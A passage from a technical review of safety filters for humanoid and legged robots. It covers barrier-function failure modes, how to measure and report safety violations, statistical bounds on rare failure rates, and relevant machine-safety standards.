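Some failures occur because the filter chooses each command without comparing what the alternatives lead to later. Morton and colleagues give the example of a humanoid walking towards a bar at head height. It can crouch forwards or lean backwards. Both movements avoid the bar at first, but the robot can complete the crouch, while leaning backwards makes it unstable. The barrier constraints give the filter no basis for choosing between them. A human operator could make that choice, but an autonomous robot needs another component to make it.

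In their second example, the robot stands still while an obstacle moves towards it. The filter's contact equations keep both feet planted, so the robot can bend but not step aside. Eventually, no permitted movement avoids a collision. Morton and colleagues suggest running a second barrier on a simple model of the robot's movement across the floor. When this barrier becomes active, it sends a safe velocity to a planner for the legs, and the whole-body filter checks the new motion. They describe this as safe in most cases, but without a firm guarantee.

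A backup filter would simulate the backward lean and detect that it ends in a fall. But if its backup controller can recover only by leaning backwards, the filter will keep the robot away from the bar even though the robot could have crouched. A learned safety value could in principle cover both movements, because it estimates the outcome of the best possible control, but it would need simulated attempts at each to learn the difference.

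Planning is another option. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a predictive filter that chooses new footholds for a real Unitree Go2. In one test, the filter moved a planned foothold from an object to a gap between objects. With a horizon of eight steps, the filter interfered less than with six, but each plan took about 400 milliseconds instead of 200. The walking policy kept running 50 times a second, so the robot remained stable while the filter planned. But an obstacle approaching at 1 metre per second would travel 40 centimetres in those 400 milliseconds. The optimizer also ran on an external computer connected to the robot by a cable.

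### Safe but stuck

A filter can satisfy its safety theorem and still leave the robot stuck forever at a point that control engineers call an undesired equilibrium. In the earlier example, where the robot's goal lay directly behind a round obstacle, there is one at the obstacle's near edge, where the filter cancels all of the robot's velocity towards the goal.

Sensor noise may free a robot from a round pillar but not from a wide, flat wall. If a small disturbance moves this robot sideways along the pillar, its controller carries it further round and it escapes. At the wall, the controller brings it back to the point directly opposite the goal.

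In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas analyse a program that combines a strict barrier constraint with a goal-seeking condition that can be relaxed. They cite a 2020 result showing that this combination can trap a robot near a round obstacle, even if its velocity is controlled directly, and that the robot returns to the same place after small disturbances. Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program to remove every undesired equilibrium inside the safe set and one of the types on its edge. The modified program keeps the safety guarantee and makes the goal locally stable, so the robot reaches it from nearby, but some undesired equilibria on the edge may remain. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies the related problems of limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same motion forever, and trajectories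 that grow without bound.

Training the policy with the filter is a good answer to this problem, but it does not prove that no trap remains.

### Sampling and abrupt commands

A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between updates at 50 Hz (50 updates a second), but only 2 millimetres at 1,000 Hz. Morton and colleagues consider the difference between continuous and sampled control negligible at around 1,000 Hz, but warn of noticeable violations and rapid switching near the edge of the safe set at around 50 Hz. Their filters run fast enough for the higher rate, which gives supporters of the second view a strong practical reply.

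Yet the simulation by Brunke and colleagues also ran at 1,000 Hz and still failed. Faster updates reduce how far the robot moves between corrections, but they don't help when the command drops out of the constraint. An engineer has to check both the barrier function and the update rate.

The theorem also assumes that the filtered command changes smoothly with the state. According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, having a solution at every state is not enough without this property. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a vehicle steering around a round obstacle, where the formula for the steering command divides by a quantity that can approach zero, so the command can change extremely quickly.

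Their remedy is to pass the command through a low-pass filter, which removes sudden changes, and treat the smoothed command as part of the robot's state. The barrier can then account for the lag from smoothing. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) also includes the command in its barriers, so a motor limit becomes a separate barrier constraint. Both approaches still need a solution that satisfies all the constraints, and Liu and colleagues assume one exists.

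### Model errors, delay and sensing

*High-order Barrier Functions*, by Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, shows how to keep the guarantee when a disturbance has a known maximum size. The method tightens the filter's condition enough to hold even if the disturbance always pushes in the worst direction. If the cart's acceleration can be wrong by up to 0.2, its stopping-distance barrier requires u ≤ −0.975 instead of u ≤ −0.775, which is just within the brakes' limit. The high-order barrier from the start of this section already required more braking than the cart has, at u ≤ −1.4, and the tightened condition would require u ≤ −1.6.

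The robot may also fail to carry out the filter's command. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) presents a filter that chooses joint accelerations for real robots running learned policies. Its barrier argument assumes that the robot produces those accelerations perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that margins help on a whole humanoid. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* reports simulations with deliberate differences between the filter's model and the robot. In one, the filter kept the robot's feet apart during a sidestep that would normally have made them collide. This supports the second view's claim that handwritten barriers can tolerate moderate model errors, though simulated errors may differ from those on a real robot.

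Delay reduces the distance the robot has left to stop. The accelerating cart at p = 0.5 had only about 0.11 seconds to spare. Sensor errors can reduce that distance too. Suppose the cart is 5 centimetres closer to the wall and 0.05 metres per second faster than its sensors indicate. The filter calculates h = 0.18, but the true value is 0.09.

Humanoid experiments give much less precise figures. Morton and colleagues name delay, sensor noise and model errors as the three main differences between their simulations and the real G1, but do not measure how much each contributed to the small violations on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effects of laser-sensor noise, control latency or communication delay on FAITH either. Their robot received a new laser scan ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between scans.

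Errors in estimating foot contact are another gap in the guarantee. Morton and colleagues can use the height and speed of the feet in the reference motion to estimate which feet should be on the ground, but this assumes flat ground and at least one planted foot. The dynamic filter's tests kept both feet planted, so its violation rates do not measure the effect of a wrong contact estimate.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes a learned safety value computed from the humanoid's vision and lidar data. Training on sensor data lets the network learn to account for imperfect measurements, but a formal proof would have to cover every image and scan the sensors could produce.

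### What each view can call formal

Under the first view, a formal guarantee is possible for the robot's mathematical model, with any task controller and any number of joints. It requires either an exact model or a version of the theorem that bounds the disturbances. The engineer must also prove the base set, enforce the constraints exactly and start the robot in a recoverable state. Yun and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements in simulation, with up to ten state variables, but they have not tested their method on hardware.

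For handwritten barriers, the formal claims cover reduced-order models. They extend to the full robots that track those models only if the tracking error shrinks at a proven rate, or if the robot is fully actuated and has unlimited torque. SHIELD can claim a limit on the probability of a violation if its learned model of the errors is accurate. The whole-body humanoid filters of Morton and colleagues enforce constraints derived from physics but do not provide a formal guarantee.

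The theorems for learned safety functions apply to the exact safety value, which the trained network estimates. Zhang and colleagues call their trained critic a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. A learned filter can have a formal guarantee if a separate program verifies the trained network against a model. Li and colleagues did this for networks with three to six inputs.

If a policy is trained with a perfect filter, the best filtered policy provably earns as much reward as the best safe policy, but any safety guarantee still comes from the filter. Without the filter, the available theorem covers robots that control their velocity directly, and it limits the depth of a violation only if the policy's largest error is known for every state the robot reaches.

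## How to count safety violations and compare filters

The whole-body humanoid filters described so far have no proof that covers the real robot, so the evidence for them is measured reductions in violations. A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted, what they compared the filter with, and how much of the task the robot still completed.

### Episodes, time steps and depth

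Suppose two simulated robots each run ten episodes of 100 time steps near a table. The first robot's hand dips 1 centimetre into the table for one step in every episode. The second robot stays clear in nine episodes, but in the tenth its arm sinks 30 centimetres into the table for 50 steps.

| Measure | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 100% | 10% |
| Unsafe time steps | 1% | 5% |
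| Worst depth | 1 cm | 30 cm |

The second robot has 90% fewer unsafe episodes than the first, but its unsafe time steps are five times as common and its worst violation is 30 times as deep.

Write h_t for the safety function at step t of an episode with T steps. The violation rate per time step is the number of steps with h_t < 0, divided by T. An episode is unsafe if h_t is negative at any step, and the violation rate per episode is the share of unsafe episodes. The depth of an episode's worst violation is

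max{0, −(lowest h_t in the episode)}

in whatever unit h has, such as metres.

These measures can give different results in real experiments too. In the self-collision test of Morton and colleagues, the kinematic filter reduced the share of frames in violation slightly more with the SONIC network (80%, from 37.7% to 7.5%) than with TWIST2 (77%). But it reduced the largest overlap far more with TWIST2 (88%) than with SONIC (47%, from 100.4 to 52.9 millimetres).

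In the unicycle test of Yun and colleagues, constrained policy optimization kept 64.2% of episodes safe, compared with 30.0% for the method with a self-adjusting penalty. But the worst violation under constrained policy optimization took the vehicle 76.94 metres past the edge of the lane, compared with 1.03 metres under the other method.

"Worst depth" also has two meanings. Morton and colleagues take the deepest violation in each trial and average over the trials, while Yun and colleagues report the single deepest violation across all episodes. The second figure can only grow as researchers run more episodes. Plotting how often violations exceed each depth would keep more information, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with violation-depth profiles.

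The share of unsafe episodes also depends on episode length. If a robot had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at every step, 10% of its 100-step episodes would be unsafe, but 63% of its 1,000-step episodes would be. The violation rate per time step depends on idle time instead. Adding an equally long period of standing still to the arm-crossing motion would halve the share of frames in violation without making the robot any safer.

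### Cost budgets and violations during training

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a fourth measure, accumulated cost. It became common with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for comparing how well learning algorithms respect constraints. The simulator charges a cost c_t whenever the robot does something unsafe, and the algorithm has to keep the expected total within a budget b:

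E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

Researchers often report the sum of costs over an episode without the discount γ. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to more robots and tasks. It assigns costs for entering hazardous areas, touching pillars, knocking over fragile vases and exceeding a speed limit, among other things. The scale of the cost depends on the task, so a cost of 10 in one task may be worse than a cost of 50 in another (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

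A policy that meets its cost budget can still be unsafe in every episode. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a target cost of 25 in its Safety-Gymnasium tests. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this target allows violations in 2.5% of steps. On a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, four standard algorithms without constraints had average costs between 718 and 960. Reducing the cost from 960 to 25 would cut it by 97%, but the robot could still exceed the limit in 25 steps of every episode. An average of 25 could also come from 39 episodes without a violation and one spent entirely over the limit.

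Violations during training need a separate count. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected researchers to increasingly train robots in the real world, where a robot should never injure anyone while exploring. The usual measure is the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli instead aim to minimise the total number of violations during training and deployment together. Both measures include the early period when the agent knows almost nothing, so neither is a good guide to the finished policy's safety.

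When a humanoid is trained entirely in simulation, violations during training harm nobody and can be useful, since FAITH's critic learns from stored violations. Such a robot should be evaluated by counting violations with the finished policy and filter, preferably on hardware. If a robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, its violations during training should be counted as well.

### Relative and absolute reductions

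If a filter lowers a violation rate from r₀ to r₁, the absolute reduction is r₀ − r₁, in percentage points. The relative reduction is (r₀ − r₁)/r₀.

In Zhang and colleagues' walking test, FAITH lowered the share of unsafe trajectories from 19.63% to 0.05%, an absolute reduction of 19.6 percentage points and a relative reduction of 99.7%. One could also describe this as a 24% increase in safety, because the share of safe trajectories rose from 80.37% to 99.95%.

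In the test with a push, FAITH lowered the share of unsafe trajectories from 78.47% to 14.55%. The relative reduction, 81%, is smaller than in ordinary walking, but the absolute reduction, 63.9 percentage points, is larger. Out of 4,096 trajectories in each test, FAITH prevented about 2,600 unsafe ones after a push and about 800 during ordinary walking.

The relative figure is the share of the original violations that the filter prevented, and the absolute figure is the number it prevented per hundred attempts. The remaining risk is r₁, which neither figure gives on its own. Even if a filter reduces violations by 81%, a robot that still enters a protected region in one of every seven trajectories after a push is not safe to stand beside.

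### Safety and task performance

A violation rate is informative only alongside a measure of task performance from the same episodes, because a robot can avoid hitting a table by never moving its arms. In the walking test, the robot starts at rest outside the protected regions, so standing still would also be safe in every trajectory.

In the quadrotor test of Yun and colleagues, violation rate alone would rank the conventional barrier filter above a policy trained with a high penalty, without a filter or a guarantee. The barrier filter was safe in every episode and the policy in 99.9% of them, but the barrier filter's typical position error was 3.71 metres, compared with 1.14 metres for the policy.

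The quadrotor was supposed to fly a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred one metre below the ceiling. A quadrotor that hovered at the centre would never break the constraint and would always be 1.5 metres from the loop. The barrier-filtered quadrotor did worse than hovering. The penalty-trained policy did somewhat better than hovering, and the learned-backup version of PS2-RL did much better, with an error of 0.59 metres.

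The penalty-trained policy was unsafe in roughly ten of 10,000 episodes, and it never rose more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling. An engineer who could train it with a slightly lower ceiling might reasonably prefer it to the barrier filter, unless the application requires a proof of safety.

Researchers sometimes also report how often the filter changed the command. Krasowski and colleagues found that a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward, but they define this rate in two ways. For filters that replace or correct an action, it is the share of steps on which the action was changed. For methods that let the agent choose only among safe actions, it compares the average size of the set of safe actions with its size when the system is at rest. These definitions measure different things, even though both can appear on the same graph.

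*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* sets a good example for hardware tests. It reports the success rate, collision rate, average speed, share of time the filter was active and smallest distance to the obstacle. These measures make it easy to spot a filter that avoids collisions by making the robot move very slowly or stopping it short of the goal.

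### Choosing and tuning the baseline

A filter looks best when compared with a controller that was never trained to respect the constraint. The unfiltered policy in FAITH's humanoid tests was such a controller, because its reward contained no safety terms. This comparison shows that the filter has an effect, but not that an engineer needs it instead of a simpler filter.

In the same walking test, the reduced-order filter had between 2 and 213 unsafe trajectories, depending on its gain. FAITH had 99% fewer violations than the version with a gain of 5, and almost the same return. It had no fewer violations than the version with a gain of 0, but its return was 13% higher. Zhang and colleagues reported results for all four gains, so readers can see that a gain of 1 comes close to FAITH on both measures. Reporting only the lowest or highest gain could have made FAITH's advantage look much larger.

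The humanoid tests left out penalty-trained policies and two other learning methods because these performed poorly on a humanoid. This is a significant gap, given how well a penalty worked for the quadrotor. The humanoid results do not show how a carefully tuned penalty would compare.

Researchers can handicap or help a competing method in less visible ways. Yun and colleagues favoured model predictive shielding by giving it a longer recovery time than their own method. But their thrust-only barrier filter for the quadrotor was handicapped, so its 3.71-metre error is weak evidence against barrier functions in general.

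Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *SPARK*, a benchmark for humanoid safety filters. They tried more than 100 settings of each filter's main parameter, from 0 to 1,000, and plotted safety against task performance, so readers can compare two filters at equal safety or at equal performance. For their other comparisons, they picked the setting that best balanced safety and performance for each filter on each task. This is fair to the filters, but it probably overstates how well they would all perform in practice, because an engineer facing a new task would not know the best setting in advance.

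### Starting states and checkpoints

Some starting states make a violation unavoidable. In their smallest test, Zhang and colleagues used a cart between walls at −1 and 1, with acceleration limited to 1, and drew its starting position and velocity uniformly from −1 to 1. A cart moving right at speed v cannot stop in time if it starts within v²/2 of the right wall. Averaged over speeds from 0 to 1, that distance is 1/6, which is 1/12 of the track's length of 2. The same holds for carts moving left, so a violation is unavoidable for about 8.3% of all starts. In their sample, it was unavoidable for 350 of 4,096 starts, or 8.5%.

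If a controller without a filter were unsafe from 40% of these starts, a perfect filter would lower the rate to 8.5%. This would look like only a 79% reduction, even though the filter had prevented every preventable violation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the safety rate only for recoverable starts and the depth of violation only for the others.

Nobody can sort a humanoid's starting states this way, because the largest control-invariant set is unknown. In the push test, Zhang and colleagues instead compared depths in the episodes where every method failed, without claiming that these were all hopeless. The average depth depends on which methods are compared, because adding one that saves some of these episodes would remove them from the set and change the other methods' averages.

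Researchers can also choose starting conditions that make violations more common. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* used ten arrangements of start, goal and obstacle for its hardware tests, always with the obstacle close to the robot's straight path. The unfiltered controller was expected to collide each time. This tests a filter efficiently, and using the same ten arrangements for every filter makes the comparison fair. But the collision rate applies only to robots heading for an obstacle, and would be much lower in a building where most paths are clear.

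The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the networks from one point in training, has a subtler effect. For the cart and the Car-Circle task, Zhang and colleagues tested each method's checkpoints from iterations 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 and kept the safest. If a method's violation rates were 4%, 1% and 4%, its reported rate would be around 1%, although the average across the three checkpoints is 3%. They applied the same rule to every method and measured the final results on fresh episodes, so luck in the episodes used for selection could not by itself produce a low reported rate. The rule still hides how unstable a method is, and it can lower the reported return of a method whose safest checkpoint is also its most conservative.

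### What counts as harm

FAITH's safety rate does not count falls as violations. After a push, FAITH narrowly beat the best reduced-order filter, partly because the robot fell away from the person, so its lead could easily disappear if falls counted. The results tables do not list falls, so readers cannot check whether it would.

The definition of a violation can also depend on who caused it. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for "passive" or "legal" safety, which excludes unavoidable violations that others cause. If a person walks into a robot that has already stopped, one study may count a collision and another may not.

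Even a simple collision count depends on the model of the robot's body. Morton and colleagues model the robot's parts as spheres, and Zhang and colleagues enlarge each link slightly. A shallow violation may therefore mean the robot came close to an object without touching it. Larger margins produce more recorded violations from the same motion, so violation rates from papers with different body models are not comparable.

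### What the benchmarks measure

A shared benchmark can fix many of these choices in advance. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms in 54 Safety-Gymnasium environments, with reward and accumulated cost as the main measures. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and aims to compare learning algorithms consistently on one platform. The safe-control-gym benchmark can disturb a robot's commands and state or change its mass. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* uses it to assess constraint satisfaction, robustness, and transfer to new conditions.

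Sun and colleagues argue that these benchmarks neglect high-dimensional robots such as humanoids. Safety-Gymnasium does include a humanoid, but its constraint is a speed limit, which does not test whether a filter can keep dozens of moving parts away from each other and from obstacles.

SPARK tests filters on a G1 robot among 10 or 50 obstacles that either float in place or move. It simplifies the robot to 17 upper-body joints and three directions of movement across the floor. Its filters output velocities and assume the robot reaches them immediately, so the benchmark barely tests motor limits or balance.

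SPARK scores safety at each time step as exp(−d²/0.0002), where d is the depth of the violation in metres, and averages the scores over the run. A 1-centimetre violation scores 0.61, a 2-centimetre violation scores 0.14, and anything beyond 5 centimetres scores almost zero. An average of 0.90 could come from a robot that is always 4.6 millimetres inside an obstacle, or from one that is deep inside an obstacle for a tenth of the time.

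Sun and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal within 200 steps without a collision. The table gives both measures for a G1 with a fixed base and 50 stationary obstacles. The safe set and sublevel safe set algorithms solve quadratic programs much like the barrier filter's, but intervene only once the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. The sliding mode algorithm adds a strong push away from the most serious violation. The potential field method moves the part of the robot nearest an obstacle as if the obstacle repelled it.

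| Filter | Obstacle safety score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 0.86 | 70% |
| Safe set algorithm | 0.68 | 87% |
| Sublevel safe set | 0.67 | 90% |
| Sliding mode algorithm | 0.59 | 95% |
| Potential field method | 0.36 | 42% |

The barrier filter has the best safety score but the second-lowest success rate. It also kept the hands further from their goals than the three filters with higher success rates, which suggests that it often failed because the hands did not reach their goals. The benchmark does not separate unavoidable collisions from those a filter could have avoided, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

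In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) reran one of SPARK's whole-body tasks with different numbers of obstacles and counted the time steps in which any part of the robot was inside an obstacle.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Sliding mode algorithm | 0 | 168 | 96 |
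| Potential field method | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

With five obstacles, four filters look equally good. The barrier filter is best with 15 obstacles, and the sliding mode algorithm is best with 30. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15. Because the study used few runs, this suggests that the particular obstacle layout affected the counts.

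The type of disturbance also changed the ranking. Errors in perceived distances made the potential field method much less safe, but it had the fewest collision steps when obstacle information arrived late. The solver repeatedly reported that it had no solution, though Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often. Their standard runs lasted 5,000 steps and those with sensor errors lasted 2,000, so 100 collision steps would be 2% of a standard run and 5% of a run with sensor errors.

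### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims a reduction in violations should state:

- what counts as a violation, including any margin around the robot's body and any harm left out, such as falls;
- the violation rates per episode and per time step, the episode length, and the depth of the violations;
- the raw counts with and without the filter, so that readers can work out both the relative and the absolute reduction;
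- task performance in the same episodes, in the task's own units, and how a robot that did nothing would score;
- results for a well-tuned simple filter and a penalty-trained policy, with the range of settings tried for each;
- how the researchers chose the starting states, whether every method had the same ones, and how many were known to be hopeless;
- which checkpoint they tested and how they picked it;
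- violations during training separately from violations afterwards, and simulated results separately from hardware results;
- how often the filter changed a command, and how often it found no command that met its constraints.

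## How much a low violation count proves

A filter with no recorded violations may not have run long enough for one to occur. The number of test episodes limits how low a failure rate the test can establish.

### The rule of three

If a robot fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence:

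p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three approximates the upper confidence limit on a failure rate after a run of trials with no failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The barrier filter of Oh and colleagues kept a simulated quadruped safe in all 50 trials against a trained adversary. A filter with a 5% chance of failing each trial would still have an 8% chance of passing all 50.

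When there are some failures, researchers often use the Wilson interval. For an observed failure rate p̂ in n trials, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

In Zhang and colleagues' walking test, FAITH failed in two of 4,096 trajectories. The confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.013% to 0.18% (about one failure in 7,500 trajectories to one in 560). The test rules out a failure rate of 1%, but the upper end of the interval is 13 times the lower end.

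Yun and colleagues had no failures in 10,000 episodes on each of their two tasks, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% per episode for both. The hourly limits differ widely because the episodes differ in length. Unicycle episodes last 20 seconds, which adds up to 55.6 hours of driving, so the failure rate could be as high as one every 18.5 hours. Quadrotor episodes last only 2.1 seconds, which adds up to 5.9 hours of flight, so the rate could be as high as one failure every two hours.

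### Comparing two filters

In the walking test, the reduced-order filter with a gain of 1 failed 12 times and FAITH failed twice. If both filters failed equally often, each of the 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. FAITH therefore probably does fail less often than the other controller in this test.

FAITH's lead after a push is much less certain. It had 596 failures, compared with 634 for the best reduced-order filter, a difference of 0.93 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

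√(0.1455 × 0.8545/4,096 + 0.1548 × 0.8452/4,096) = 0.79 percentage points

The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so two equally safe filters would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 points in favour of the reduced-order filter to 2.5 points in favour of FAITH.

Zhang and colleagues could compare the two filters more precisely using the same simulations. They pick out the starting states where every method failed, which implies that they ran every method from the same states. In a paired comparison, only the states where exactly one of the two filters failed matter. FAITH failed from 38 fewer states than the other filter, so if there are D such states, its lead is 38/√D standard errors. With D = 200, where FAITH failed in 81 and the other filter in 119, the lead would be 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.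 With D = 1,000, it would be 1.2 again. The paper does not report D.

Pairing helps most when the starting state largely determines the outcome, as when a hard push makes every filter fail. Both filters must face the same state and the same push, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but only roughly possible on a real robot.

### One trained policy or many

These calculations all treat each episode as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable for evaluating one finished policy if researchers draw its starting states independently. This is wrong for evaluating the training method, because retraining with a different random seed could produce a policy with different weaknesses.

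The quadrotor results of Yun and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Across the ten policies trained with a low penalty, 47.3% of the episodes were safe. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent gives an interval from 46.3% to 48.3%. Yun and colleagues' interval, calculated from the differences between seeds, runs from 7.2% to 89.7%.

A standard formula expresses this loss of information as an effective sample size. With m episodes per seed and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of episodes from the same seed, N episodes are worth

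N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 episodes per seed and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 episodes are worth about 99.

Training with even three random seeds can reveal a problem that a single run could miss. In the double-integrator test, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of FAITH without the stored episodes in which the backup actor runs the robot. Its safety rate from recoverable starts averaged 83.87% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 27.92 points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, these figures imply that two runs were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe about 52% of the time, so a single run would probably have made the method look nearly perfect.

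For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues do not say how many policies they trained, and the spreads in their tables show variation between episodes. The two failures in 4,096 trajectories are therefore good evidence about the tested policy but little evidence about what a second training run would produce.

The rule of three also applies to training seeds. On the unicycle, all ten policies trained with a high penalty were safe in every episode. This result is still consistent with up to 26% of training runs producing a policy that would fail such a test.

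Researchers can account for this by resampling whole groups instead of single trials. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by AI agents, has three versions of each of its 40 tasks. Its statistical tests keep the three together because a robot that fails one version is more likely to fail the others.

### What machine-safety standards demand

Safety engineers express reliability as dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, the basic standard for safety-related machine controls, has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, according to the component maker IDEC. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range for level e as one in 100 million hours to one in 10 million hours.

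The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required safety functions by default to meet level d and use an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition largely replaces this rule with a default level for each function. A protective stop and a speed limit need level d, and an emergency stop needs level c. The weakest robots usually need only level b. In September 2026, the EU recognised the new edition as a way to show compliance with its machinery law.

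The new edition also lets engineers omit redundant hardware if the dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member says this limit is just below the middle of the range for level d, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and roughly matches what the older redundant designs achieved.

The rule of three gives the failure-free running time that would demonstrate each rate at 95% confidence.

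| Requirement | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Level d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| ISO 10218:2025, without redundancy | 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 million | 770 |
| Level e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |

A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need about nine months to reach 6.8 million hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 10.7 million hours. Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 unicycle episodes of 20 seconds each, and it would take 1.2 billion such episodes to reach 6.8 million hours.

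The comparison is somewhat unfair because the unicycle's reference path leaves the lane four times per episode, and the filter has to act each time. A robot at work might need its filter far less often. If it needed the filter once an hour, and each of the 40,000 excursions counted as an independent test, the limit would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is still about 170 times the ISO 10218 figure.

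Manufacturers calculate these rates from how long components last and the share of faults the machine's self-checks detect, rather than by running a robot for centuries. For example, a single-channel design with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and self-checks that catch 90% of dangerous faults has a rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷.

Such a calculation covers random hardware faults, like a broken sensor. A critic that overrates a command has a systematic fault, which recurs whenever the robot meets the same situation. The committee member writing in ELE Times considers systematic failures the greater concern in complex technology. Standards address them mainly through planning, reviews and tests during development. The software section of the current ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by DGUV,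 Germany's statutory accident insurers. So the hourly rates are a useful benchmark for a learned filter, but meeting one would not be enough to certify it.

Humanoids have no finished international safety standard. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including those with two or four legs. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Humanoids are harder to make safe than robot arms because they fall over without power, whereas engineers can usually make an arm safe by stopping it and cutting the power.

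China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. The *Beijing Daily* (北京日报), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), reports a required success rate of at least 90% for picking up rigid objects with one arm, and a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. A robot could demonstrate 90% success with 29 successful grasps in a row. Requirements of this kind test whether a robot can do useful work, and a robot that meets them could still be far too dangerous to work beside.

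### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover easy cases. An adversarial search looks for the starting states, pushes or obstacle positions that make the robot fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulations near the failure boundary, which it defines as the conditions where the policy succeeds half the time. This shows engineers which conditions to avoid or retrain on.

A failure found this way proves that the filter can fail in the simulator. The share of failures during the search is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks unusual conditions. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed them. ROBOGATE's deployment test requires zero collisions, but how much a pass proves depends on the number of runs. A policy that collides on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 runs.

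### Estimating rare failure rates

Importance sampling also makes dangerous conditions more common in testing, but corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one shove in 10,000 is hard in normal use, and the robot falls after half of the hard shoves but never after a gentle one. Its true failure rate is 0.005%, and 1,000 ordinary tests would probably include no failures at all. If the engineer makes half of the test shoves hard, about 250 of the 1,000 tests end in a fall. Hard shoves are now 5,000 times as common as in normal use, so each fall counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 250 falls add up to 0.05 failures in 1,000 tests, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.005%, with a standard error of about 5% of that estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 6.7 million shoves to be as precise.

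This only works if the engineer knows how often hard shoves occur in normal use. If they are ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The engineer also has to keep testing gentle shoves in case some cause falls. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws some tests from the distribution expected in normal use and others from a region where a model predicts failures. If at least a tenth come from the normal-use distribution, no failure gets a weight above ten, which keeps a single unexpected failure from dominating the estimate. The method gives a high-confidence bound on the failure probability across a proposed set of starting states.

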